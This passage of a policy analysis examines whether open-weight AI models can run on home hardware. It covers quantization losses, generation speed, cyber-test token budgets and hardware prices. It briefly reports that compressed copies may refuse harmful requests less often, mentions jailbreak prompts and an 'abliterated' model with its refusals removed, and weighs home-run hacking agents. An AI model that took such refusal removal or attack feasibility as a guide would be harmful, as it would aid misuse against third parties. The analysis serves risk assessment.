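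Below 4 bits, the choice of format matters even more. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) tested 13 llama.cpp formats on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The original model averaged 69.5 across five benchmarks, and the better 4-bit formats averaged about 69.2. The three 3-bit formats ranged from 68.8 down to 65.5. With the smallest of them, the GSM8K score fell from 77.6 to 68.3, but the score on a multiple-choice common-sense test barely moved, so an assessor who checked only that test would have missed most of the decline.

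### Larger losses on hard problems and long texts

Reasoning models might be expected to suffer more, because they write thousands of tokens of working before they answer and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested this on models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using mathematics, science and programming problems. With the better of two methods at each precision, the average loss was:

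| Model | Loss at 4 bits | Loss at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.4 points | 10.7 points |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |

Scores fell most on the hardest problems. On AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, the 32-billion-parameter model in the table, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, lost about 10 points at 3 bits. QwQ-32B, which is the same size but learned through reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for success), lost about 15. Models of the same size and precision can therefore lose different amounts, so a regulator can't use a general table to predict the loss.

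The same study also compressed the KV cache. At 4 bits, the method that worked better on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models lowered their average scores by less than a point, but it lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 63 to 6. Storing the cache at 4 bits would halve the sizes calculated earlier for Qwen3-32B, which assumed one byte per number.

Compression can also make a model worse at handling long inputs. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five models on finding facts hidden in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, checking claims about whole novels, and writing biographies and stories. Average scores fell by less than a point with both 8-bit methods, and by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points with the three 4-bit methods. The 4-bit losses in finding facts grew with the length of the text and tended to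 be larger in languages other than English.

Compression can damage a model far more than the averages suggest. With the weakest 4-bit method, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a multilingual test of finding hidden facts, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is almost the same size, gained 0.6. Some widely used software applies that method by default, so a careless user could easily end up with a badly damaged copy, but a rule about misuse should assume that users will try more than one method.

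Agents complicate the measurement because they can often recover from their own errors. In one case in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), the share of an agent's tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent at 4 bits, but the final scores hardly changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task. An attacker working on a copy of some software could also retry freely, but one probing a live system might set off an alarm with each failed attempt. At lower precision, agents can no longer recover. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), which tested three models using tools in Polish, advises against running them below 3 bits for agent work.

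### Dangerous abilities and refusals

Most of these studies measure general ability, whereas risk policy is concerned with specific harms. For cybersecurity there is some direct evidence. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, gave Qwen models ten tasks in which an agent had to demonstrate a known software flaw. Each version attempted every task three times. The compressed copies did about as well as the originals:

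| Model and precision | Solved by the copy, of 30 runs | Solved by the 16-bit original |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, 8 bits | 17 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, 4 bits | 19 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, 8 bits | 18 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, 4 bits | 15 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 8 bits | 21 | 21 |

The 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5 27B has 14 GB of weights, compared with 54 GB for the original, so it fits on a 24 GB graphics card. A rule on cyber risk that counted only the original would miss this copy, even though it did equally well on this test.

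However, the test is weak evidence about harder attacks. On the four hardest tasks, the original Qwen3.5 27B succeeded in only one of 12 runs, so its score had almost no room to fall. The team also didn't test anything below 4 bits. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) did find a loss in models trained for security work and compressed with a basic method. At 4 bits, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.8 points and the 8-billion-parameter model lost about 4. At 8 bits, both lost less than 1 percent.

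No equivalent study of biological abilities appears to have been published. The nearest substitute is GPQA, a test that mixes biology questions with physics and chemistry. Zhao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 scored 52.2 on GPQA uncompressed and 52.0 at 4 bits, but 43.7 in a standard 2-bit format. Exam questions are a poor guide to whether a model can help someone fix a failed laboratory procedure, so the effect of compression on biological risk remains largely unknown.

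Compressing a model can make it refuse harmful requests more or less often. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and format, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed the same or nearly the same. Kaya found that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get past a model's refusals) 10.3 points less often than the original. Under a different test, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful text more often. The effect depended on the particular rounding errors, and other 4-bit formats left the same models' refusals unchanged.

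For very small models, the average change may be modest. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. After checking automatic judgements against human ones, they estimated that 4-bit compression raised harmful compliance by 2.6 points. A program that searched for typical refusal phrases had recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals, so part of that drop came from the measuring tool.

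Refusals matter less for local models than for hosted ones, because a determined user can train them away at any precision. They still affect people without the skill or patience to do that. A developer's refusal tests on the original model don't establish that a copy compressed by someone else will refuse the same requests.

### Models that developers publish at 4 bits

All these comparisons need a higher-precision original, and some models don't have one. OpenAI compressed the expert weights in gpt-oss, which make up over 90 percent of the parameters, during the later stage of training that taught the models to reason and use tools. It published no 16-bit version, so the scores in the model card already reflect any performance lost to compression.

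Training a model in its final format lets it adapt to the rounding. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) tested MXFP4, the format used for gpt-oss, on another model. Rounding after training kept 88.1 percent of the original's average score. Further training in the format, combined with a mathematical rearrangement of the weights, raised this to 95.4 percent. A developer who plans for 4 bits can therefore offer a better small model than users could make by rounding a large one.

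This makes simple estimates of a model's size unreliable. An assessor who assumed 16 bits per parameter would estimate 42 GB for gpt-oss-20b, three times its actual 13.7 GB. An assessor could also underestimate the space a compressed model needs by assuming that users can shrink any published file to a quarter of its size, as they can with a 16-bit model. For gpt-oss-20b, that would mean a 3.4 GB file, or about 1.3 bits per parameter, well below anything these studies tested. Kimi K3 is also close to its practical minimum size. Even at 2.7 bits per parameter, it would take up about 945 GB.

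The reference version should therefore be the best one the developer has published, whatever its precision. Converting gpt-oss-20b to 16 bits would make the file larger but wouldn't add any detail to the published weights.

### Two ways a rule can misjudge a compressed model

A rule based on the size of the full-precision file would miss Muse Glimmer, as explained earlier. It would also miss models whose developers publish no smaller version, because users can make one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the larger model in the reasoning table above, takes up about 65 GB at 16 bits, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Zhao and colleagues found no measurable loss at 4 bits and an average loss of 0.68 percent in llama.cpp's 3-bit format. A 32 GB limit on published files would keep this model from counting as locally runnable, although a nearly identical compressed copy fits on the card.

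Making such a copy takes little effort. Kurt's paper gives a one-line command that names the original, the new file and the format. Many users don't need to run it, because others have already published copies. *QUASAR* (2026) lists 4-bit copies of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from five publishers. A file-size rule is also easy to evade, since a developer could double the size of a 16-bit file by publishing it at 32 bits without changing what the model can do.

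Testing the full model on a server leads to the opposite error if the home user can run only a heavily compressed copy. On an RTX 5090, this affects models between about 48 billion and 79 billion parameters, which are the most the card can hold with a short context in typical 4-bit and 2-bit files, respectively. (The earlier limit of 53 billion assumed a slightly more compact 4-bit format.) Smaller models fit at 4 bits, and the server test is usually a fair guide to them. Models within the range have to run at lower precision, so the server score may be far too high. DeepSeek-V3's score on AIME, for example, fell from 38.3 to 15.4 in the standard 2-bit format.

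However, an assessor can't assume every 2-bit copy is weak. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 0.94 percent on average in a 2-bit format from Unsloth that gives sensitive parameters more bits. R1 and V3 were trained differently, so comparing them doesn't show how much of R1's smaller loss is due to the format. But a rule that exempted all 2-bit copies would exempt this one too.

### A required share of the full model's score

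A better approach is to set the amount of ability a copy must keep, and let the number of bits follow from that:

retained share = compressed copy's score / reference version's score

Kurtić and colleagues already report this figure, which they call recovery. To use it in a rule, an assessor would choose a test of the harm in question, run it on the reference version and on the best available copies at several sizes, and find the smallest copy that keeps the required share. The assessor would then enter that copy's size into the memory formula.

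The choice of test can decide the result. These are the scores that Zhao and colleagues report for DeepSeek-V3, whose original weights are at 8 bits:

| Test | Original | 4 bits | Standard 2 bits | Share kept at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.1 | 88.1 | 84.3 | 96% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 52.2 | 52.0 | 43.7 | 84% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 37.4 | 29.1 | 80% |
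| AIME (competition mathematics) | 38.3 | 41.7 | 15.4 | 40% |

If the required share were 90 percent, the 2-bit copy would count as the same model for general knowledge but not for science, programming or mathematics. The 4-bit copy would count on all four tests. (Its higher AIME score is probably chance, because the test has only 30 questions.)

Multiple-choice scores need to be corrected for guessing, which earns about 25 percent when each question has four options. Subtracting this from both GPQA scores lowers the retained share from 84 to 68 percent. Very low scores can also make the retained share almost meaningless. On the four hardest security tasks, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5 27B succeeded twice and the original once, which gives a retained share of 200 percent. The test has to be easy enough for the original to pass fairly often, or long enough to make small differences reliable.

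Copies would also need to be rechecked against the required share as compression methods improve, because a better 3-bit format can let a model pass where its earlier 3-bit copy failed. Repeated testing takes a lot of computing time, as García-Carrasco and colleagues used about 100 hours for just ten tasks. A regulator could reduce the testing by presuming that a good 4-bit copy matches the original, and requiring tests of smaller copies only when the 4-bit copy is too large to fit. The evidence supports this presumption for general ability, but less firmly for long texts and hardly at all for biology.

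A copy that fails to keep the required share may still be dangerous, because the share measures how much the model has lost, not what it can still do. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 3-bit copies of two 32-billion-parameter models each took up about 14.5 GB, roughly the same as a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and scored around 17 points higher on programming problems. Someone with a small graphics card would do better with either of the compressed large models than with the uncompressed small one. A failing copy therefore needs its own risk test before a rule can exempt it.

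## Speed: how fast a model must run to matter

A copy of a model can fit on a home computer, keep nearly all the original's ability and still be too slow to use. How fast it has to be depends on the task. Someone who wants a single piece of advice can leave the machine running overnight, while an agent attacking a computer network may use tens of millions of tokens.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

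Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model reads the prompt. The chip can process many tokens in parallel because the whole prompt is available from the start, and each weight it fetches from memory serves all of them. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it, and the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token. Patel and Singh (2026) conclude in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that computing power limits prefill, while memory bandwidth (the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second) limits decode.

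According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip running a 7-billion-parameter model can do enough arithmetic for roughly 10,000 tokens a second, but can read the model's weights only about 145 times a second. With a single user, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, so extra arithmetic power would not make it generate text any faster.

Home machines also read much faster than they write. In a user's test on the benchmark page oMLX's *Qwopus3.5-122B-A10B-Kimi-K2.6-destill-healed-abliterated*, an Apple computer with an M5 Max chip and 128 GB of memory read 1,530 tokens a second and wrote 67. The model has 122 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active. ("Abliterated" means that someone has altered the model to stop it refusing requests.)

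### The bandwidth bound

For one user, writing speed has a simple upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

To generate each token, the hardware must read the weights used for that token plus the KV cache. Nvidia's RTX 5090 can read 1,792 GB a second. A dense model with 30 billion parameters takes up 16.2 GB at 0.54 bytes per parameter, the 4-bit figure used for the memory limits. The card can therefore generate at most about 110 tokens, or roughly 80 words, a second.

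A long context lowers the limit. With an empty cache, Qwen3-32B could write at most about 101 tokens a second on this card. With 68,000 tokens of context, the median for Copilot's agent, the card must also read 8.9 GB of cache for each new token, and the limit falls to 67.

Quantization raises the limit on speed because smaller weights take less time to read. Patel and Singh calculate that going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights quadruples the limit, about as much as the bandwidth of Nvidia's data-centre chips grew over two generations.

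Mixture-of-experts models are faster still, because the chip reads only the active parameters for each token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it reads about 1.8 GB per token, a ninth as much as for a dense model of 30 billion parameters, so the model's limit is near 1,000 tokens a second. A speed test should therefore count active parameters, though a memory test should not.

Real speeds are lower than the bound. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026), a 1.48-billion-parameter model classified texts on an RTX 3090, an older gaming card. Its best measured speed was 200 texts a second, 63 percent of the bound of 316. At the same efficiency, the 30-billion-parameter model would write about 70 tokens a second on an RTX 5090. It might do better, because some of the lost time is spent starting each calculation, which matters less when the calculations are larger. For a flagship phone running an 8-billion-parameter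 model at 4 bits, Patel and Singh put the bound at 19 tokens a second, which they say is in line with observed speeds.

When part of the model is outside the card's memory, the slower connection limits how fast the card can read those weights, as *LIMINAL* (2025) notes for offloading. The same formula applies to a model on disk. Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters take up about 56 GB at 0.54 bytes each. A drive that reads 10 GB a second would need 5.6 seconds for each token, so a 10,000-token answer would take over 15 hours.

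### Very large models on laptops

Several programmers have built software that runs models this way. One such program, WASTE, runs the whole of Kimi K3 on a 64 GB MacBook Pro at 0.32 to 0.34 tokens a second, according to its developers' post on Moonshot AI's download page for the model. That is about three seconds per token, nearly twice as fast as the estimate above.

WASTE is faster mainly because it reads less from the disk. It keeps in memory the 27 GB of weights that every token uses and stores the experts at about 3 bits per parameter, which leaves roughly 17 GB to read for each token. The laptop's internal drive also reads 12.8 GB a second, faster than the drive in the example. With a USB drive that reads 0.94 GB a second, the developers put the time at thirteen seconds per token.

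Willison (2026) noted similar demonstrations in March. One person ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in 48 GB of memory, another ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on a 96 GB MacBook Pro, and a third ran the Qwen model on an iPhone. Smaller models run much faster. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, wrote almost 27 tokens a second on a 128 GB laptop, according to *ds4 Review*, andrew.ooo's review of an inference program by the software developer Salvatore Sanfilippo.

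| Model | Total parameters | Machine | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | MacBook Pro, 64 GB | 0.32–0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | iPhone | 0.6 |
| Kimi-Linear | 48 billion | MacBook Pro, with WASTE limited to 8 GB | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | MacBook Pro, 128 GB | 26.7 |
| Qwopus3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | Apple M5 Max, 128 GB | 67 |

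The claim that a home computer can't run Kimi K3 is therefore true only if "run" implies some minimum speed. Anyone who makes the claim, or writes it into a rule, has to state that speed.

The demonstrations are weaker evidence that people can do much with the largest models. WASTE processes a prompt at only 0.47 tokens a second, barely faster than it generates text. Prompt processing, or prefill, is normally fast because one fetch of the weights serves many tokens, but different tokens need different experts. Processing 16 tokens together rather than one by one cuts the data WASTE fetches by a factor of only 2.35. A short question takes a minute or two to process, but a prompt of Copilot's median length would take about 40 hours.

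The laptop copy is also less precise than the one Moonshot published. The developers checked that WASTE does its calculations correctly, but that check doesn't show how well the 3-bit copy answers questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash raises the same issue, because its weights must average less than 4 bits each to fit in 128 GB. For either model, an assessor would need to measure how much of the original's score the copy keeps.

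The results in the lower half of the table matter more for policy. They show speeds high enough for ordinary work, either with models several times larger than the limit for a single gaming card or with a model that uses less memory than most laptops have.

### How slow is too slow

Live conversation needs the most speed. *Human-Less LLM Serving* puts the typical target for commercial services at 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens a second. The first token should arrive within two seconds in a chat and within 0.2 seconds in a voice call. A model that talked to fraud victims on the phone would have to come close to these speeds, and Kimi K3 on a laptop is about 30 times too slow.

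Someone seeking advice on a dangerous procedure could manage with a much slower model. At 0.33 tokens a second, a 10,000-token answer takes about eight and a half hours, so a question asked in the evening is answered by morning. Follow-up questions would be frustratingly slow, at roughly one a night, but someone who has spent months planning an attack might accept that. A rule that counted only models running at 10 tokens a second or more would miss this use.

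For propaganda, total output matters more than waiting time. A computer that generates 10 tokens a second produces 864,000 a day, enough for about 1,300 articles of 500 words. Even at a tenth of that speed, it could fill a fake news site with about 130 articles a day.

Agents need by far the most tokens, because they have to try things, look at the results and try again. A speed that gives one person a good answer overnight may be much too slow for an agent attacking a network.

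### Token budgets in cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes the token limits it uses. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, models had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The limit was 100 million tokens for "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

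AISI also raised the token limit on the short tasks, to 50 million per attempt, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, so a tester who stopped at almost any earlier point would miss some successes.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how these limits affect the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

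This is how long a single machine would take to write each of AISI's budgets:

| Budget | Kimi K3 on a laptop, 0.33 tokens a second | 10 tokens a second | 110 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 88 days | 2.9 days | 6.3 hours |
| 50 million | 4.8 years | 58 days | 5.3 days |
| 100 million | 9.6 years | 116 days | 10.5 days |

These times are upper limits, because an agent doesn't generate every token in its budget. AISI counts total tokens, and its reported costs suggest that most of them are context the model has already seen. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or 85 cents per million tokens, which is far below Anthropic's price for newly written text. Providers charge much less for context they have kept in a cache. The same number of tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

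The time could be much shorter. In one set of coding records described earlier, models processed 357 tokens of context for every token they wrote. If the same ratio held for The Last Ones, a 100-million-token run would include about 280,000 written tokens. A machine writing 10 tokens a second could produce those in under eight hours.

It would also have to read the other 99.7 million tokens, unless it had kept them in the KV cache. At the 1,530 tokens a second in the oMLX test, reading them from scratch would take about 18 hours. That estimate is optimistic, because reading slows as the context grows. Even so, a run that appears to need 116 days might finish in a few days, so an assessor can't judge whether the run is practical at home without separate counts of the tokens read and written.

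In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and reached step 17 on average. At that rate, an attacker would need about ten attempts for one success.

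On the 64 GB laptop, writing alone would take around ten days per attempt, even with the favourable ratio from the coding records. Ten attempts would take over three months, plus the time for reading, which is very slow. Kimi K3's success is therefore good evidence about what someone could do with a server, but not with a laptop. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and a real security team would have much longer to notice an attacker this slow.

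### Serving several requests at once

A machine can generate more text in total by processing several requests at once, which is called batching. The chip fetches a weight once and uses it for the next token of every request before fetching another. Arithmetic rarely limits speed when a chip serves one user, so the extra calculations add little time. Companies that host models rely on batching, and home users can do it too.

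In the oMLX test, the computer generated 69.6 tokens a second for one request, 97 in total for two and 119.8 for four. Each of the four requests ran at only 30 tokens a second, but their combined output was 1.7 times that of a single request. A dense model would usually gain more, because requests to a mixture-of-experts model use different experts and so share fewer of the weights.

ds4's developers report that a server with eight older Nvidia L40S cards produces 120 tokens a second in total across several sessions. At that rate, about 10 million tokens a day, the server would get through AISI's largest budget in ten days, even if it had to generate every token.

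Batching helps an attacker who wants many separate attempts at the same task, or many fake articles, but it doesn't speed up a single long attempt in which each step depends on the one before. A graphics card whose memory is nearly full with one long context also has no room for a second request's KV cache. A speed test should therefore use total output for work that can be split into separate requests, and the speed of a single request for work that can't.

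### Ord's argument about inference spending

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has drawn out what this dependence on tokens means for policy. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from the observation that developers can improve results in two ways. They can spend more computation on training a model, or they can let the finished model do more work on each task. Drawing on earlier research, he suggests a rule of thumb for combining them, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

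effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 operations. If users apply 10,000 times the normal amount of computation to a task, the effect is like adding 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations. A legal threshold based on training compute could leave this model out even though it works as well as the models the law is meant to cover.

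Whoever runs an open-weight model has to pay for the inference. Ord argues that if the best results require huge amounts of inference, open-weight models become less useful to their users and also less dangerous. Stolen weights lose value for the same reason.

Ord's rule gives a rough idea of how much a slow machine matters. At 10 tokens a second, a person can produce about 6 million tokens in a week, or 6 percent of AISI's largest token budget. Under the rule, cutting the budget that much is like using a model trained with about a seventh of the compute. The loss is noticeable but not overwhelming, and the person can reduce it by waiting longer or buying a faster machine.

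AISI's results support the basic claim for hacking, since a budget 20 times larger let models handle tasks seven times as long. But Ord expects extra inference to help most where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and AISI found that every model it tested on HealthBench, a set of health questions, stopped improving within its usual budget. If advice on biological weapons behaves more like health questions than like hacking, running a model on a slow home computer would delay the advice but make it little worse. Ord's reassurance about open-weight models would then apply much more to cyberattacks than to biology.

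Ord also describes a case in which the reassurance fails. Developers can use large amounts of inference during training, collect the best results and train the model to produce them directly. Part of the benefit is then in the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it without repeating the inference. AISI found that newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens than older ones, so a task that takes more tokens than a home user can generate today may take fewer with a later model.

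An assessor who tests a model on a server therefore has to compare the test's budget with what the local machine could manage:

local token budget = tokens per second × seconds the user is willing to wait

A home machine that writes 10 tokens a second produces about 26 million in a month. If a model had to write all of the 30 million tokens that AISI found necessary for The Last Ones, a month's output would fall just short, and treating a success at 100 million tokens as something a home user could achieve would be a false alarm. But a test that stops at 2.5 million tokens covers less than three days of the same machine's output, so relying on a low score could leave a loophole for anyone prepared to wait longer.

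A single budget chosen as a compromise would still be wrong for most users. AISI now runs its tests at several budgets and recommends publishing the success rate at each one. An assessor can then use these results to look up the success rate for a slow laptop, a fast gaming card or a rented server without repeating the test. The results would be more useful if they also included the number of tokens the model wrote, since the computer in the oMLX test took about 23 times as long to write a token as to read one.

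## Hardware cost: whose machine, and whether a rented one counts

Anyone who can pay for a bigger machine can get past most limits on memory and speed. A definition of "locally runnable" therefore needs a budget, or some other way to specify whose machines count. It also needs to specify whether the user must own the machine, because renting a server for a day costs less than buying a top gaming card.

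### From a phone to a server

| Class of hardware | Memory | US price, late 2026 | Example models it can run at a useful speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent phone | 8–16 GB, shared | usually owned already | none |
| Ordinary laptop or desktop | 16–32 GB, shared | usually owned already | gpt-oss-20b |
| Mid-range gaming card | 16 GB | $449 in August | gpt-oss-20b |
| Top gaming card | 32 GB | $6,599 | Muse Glimmer, quantized |
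| Small AI workstation | 64 GB, shared | $4,999 | Muse Glimmer in full, barely |
| The same workstation with more memory | 128 GB, shared | more than $4,999 | Muse Glimmer in full |
| Workstation graphics card | 96 GB | $13,250 | Muse Glimmer in full |
| Server with eight H200 chips | 1,128 GB | at least $159,000 (estimated below) | Kimi K3, with a second server |

Most people who might try a model on a phone or laptop already have the device, so they pay nothing extra. By Langer's rule of thumb, a 4-bit model with 7 billion parameters fits in 8 GB and one with 14 billion fits in 12 GB. A phone can therefore run small models, but gpt-oss-20b would leave it almost no memory for anything else.

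The mid-range card is AMD's RX 9060 XT, at the lowest price in Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026), though it probably costs more now. The top card is the RTX 5090, and the 96 GB card is Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000. Wccftech (2026) reported the RTX PRO 6000's price around the middle of the year.

Hardware with more memory doesn't always cost more. *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (Kampman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, starts at $4,999 with 64 GB. That is $1,600 less than an RTX 5090, which has half the memory. But the Spark reads its memory at about 273 GB a second, compared with 1,792 for the RTX 5090. By the bandwidth formula, the smaller quantized version of Muse Glimmer could write at most 16 tokens a second on the Spark and 107 on the RTX 5090. A rule that counted machines under $5,000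 would therefore include the Spark and exclude the RTX 5090, while a rule that required 20 tokens a second from this model would include only the RTX 5090.

Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights are too big even for the server in the last row. The model would fit on an eight-chip server only if each chip had more than 195 GB of memory, as some newer chips do.

### How memory prices changed in 2026

The RTX 5090 cost $1,999 at its launch in early 2025 and $4,288 in August 2026. In September, the large US retailers ran out, leaving third-party sellers, and TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* found one version listed at $9,659. Stock had returned by mid-November, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* put the cheapest at $6,599. In Germany, the cheapest RTX 5090 cost over €5,200 in September, against an official price of €2,099, according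 to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026).

AI data centres are buying so much memory that less is left for everyone else. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, estimates that memory and storage chips make up 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will make up 68 percent in 2027. 蘇's *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (2026), a report for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, describes manufacturers moving production towards servers, which limits the supply of the graphics memory used in new gaming cards.

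The Chinese finance site 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) cites TrendForce figures that put the rise in contract prices of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, at about 80 percent in the second quarter, 40 percent in the third and 20 percent in the fourth. Together, those rises would triple the price in nine months (1.8 × 1.4 × 1.2 = 3.02). Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a lower TrendForce forecast for conventional DRAM in the fourth quarter, 10 to 15 percent, which would bring the price to about 2.8 times its starting level.

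The shortage affects cheaper hardware too. In early November, TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported that graphics card prices had risen 35 percent in three months. The 64 GB Spark is also a product of the shortage. Nvidia halved the memory to offer a more affordable model, according to Funk's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (2026).

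DRAM prices look unlikely to fall soon. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) lists TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027, which add up to a further rise of 8 to 31 percent over the year.

### What people can buy and what they already own

A rule could count any machine that sells for less than a set price, or any machine that more than a set share of people already own. This year the two rules would have given different results. A $5,000 price limit would have included the RTX 5090 in August and excluded it in November, although most people who owned one in August still had it.

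Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) gives the RTX 4090's launch price as $1,599 and notes that Nvidia has stopped making the series. A rule based on the price of new hardware would have no current price for the card, but existing cards can still run the quantized version of Muse Glimmer that Meta made for 24 GB of memory.

The better line depends on the harm. Someone who spends months planning an attack might well buy a machine for it, so the relevant figure is what they could afford. For harms that grow with the number of people involved, such as casual harassment or small-scale fraud, what people already own is a better guide. Few people would spend thousands of dollars on a machine for that, but many might misuse one they already had.

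The best-known evidence on ownership is a monthly survey of computers that use Steam, the largest online store for PC games. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026), a Hungarian report on the November results, gives these shares:

| Memory | Share of Steam computers, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 8 GB on the graphics card | 35.01% |
| 12 GB on the graphics card | 20.81% |
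| 16 GB on the graphics card | 17.07% |
| 24 GB on the graphics card | 2.32% |
| 16 GB of ordinary memory | 41.39% |
| 32 GB of ordinary memory | 37.38% |

Far fewer people can therefore run Muse Glimmer than gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's guidance for gpt-oss-20b is 16 GB of memory, and at least 79 percent of these computers have 16 or 32 GB of ordinary memory. Only 2.32 percent have a 24 GB card for Muse Glimmer, so by this count gpt-oss-20b has about 34 times as many potential users. The true ratio is somewhat lower, because some people have 32 GB cards and others would accept slower output from keeping part of Muse Glimmer in ordinary memory. Almost no households can run Kimi K3 at a useful speed.

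These shares are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. In July, 25.9 percent of Steam computers had 16 GB cards and 25.32 percent had 8 GB cards, according to PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* (2026). By November, the 16 GB share had apparently fallen by a third, which is hard to believe. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, thinks the swings in the November results look more like a sampling error or a change in how the survey detects memory. HotHardware had already suspected a quirk in July, because the most common individual cards were older or cheaper ones with less memory.

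Steam users are also more likely than most people to own a powerful graphics card, because they play games on PCs. A regulator who applied the survey's percentages to all households would therefore overestimate how many could run Muse Glimmer. The survey is less useful for counting AI enthusiasts, who may own a Mac with a lot of shared memory or a workstation without Steam installed.

### Buying a server or renting one

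Nvidia doesn't publish a retail price for a server with eight H200 chips, but the price of the 96 GB workstation card gives a rough estimate. It takes 12 of those cards to match the server's memory, and at $13,250 each they would cost $159,000. Kimi K3 needs two such servers, which would cost $318,000 by this estimate. The actual cost is probably higher, because data-centre chips use faster and more expensive memory.

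The chips are also only part of the expense. Langer estimates that they make up 30 to 40 percent of the true investment and recommends multiplying the hardware price by 2.5 to 3 to cover the rest, which includes power and cooling. That gives $795,000 to $954,000. (A half-joking shopping list for Kimi K3 that circulated among enthusiasts, Langer writes, began with a hardware budget in the high six figures.)

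Renting is much cheaper for short jobs. At Hyperstack's price of $64 an hour, the costs are:

| Time on a rented machine running Kimi K3 | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An evening | 4 | $256 |
| A weekend | 48 | $3,072 |
| Ten days | 240 | $15,360 |
| A year without a break | 8,760 | $560,640 |

The number of hours at which buying becomes cheaper is:

break-even hours = cost of owning / hourly rent

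Counting only the $318,000 hardware estimate, buying breaks even with renting after about 4,970 hours, or nearly seven months of continuous use. Counting the full cost of ownership, it takes 12,400 to 14,900 hours. Langer puts the real utilisation of company hardware at 40 to 65 percent, so a company would need roughly two to four years to break even on the full cost. Buying can make sense for a company with steady work, but not for someone who wants the model for one project.

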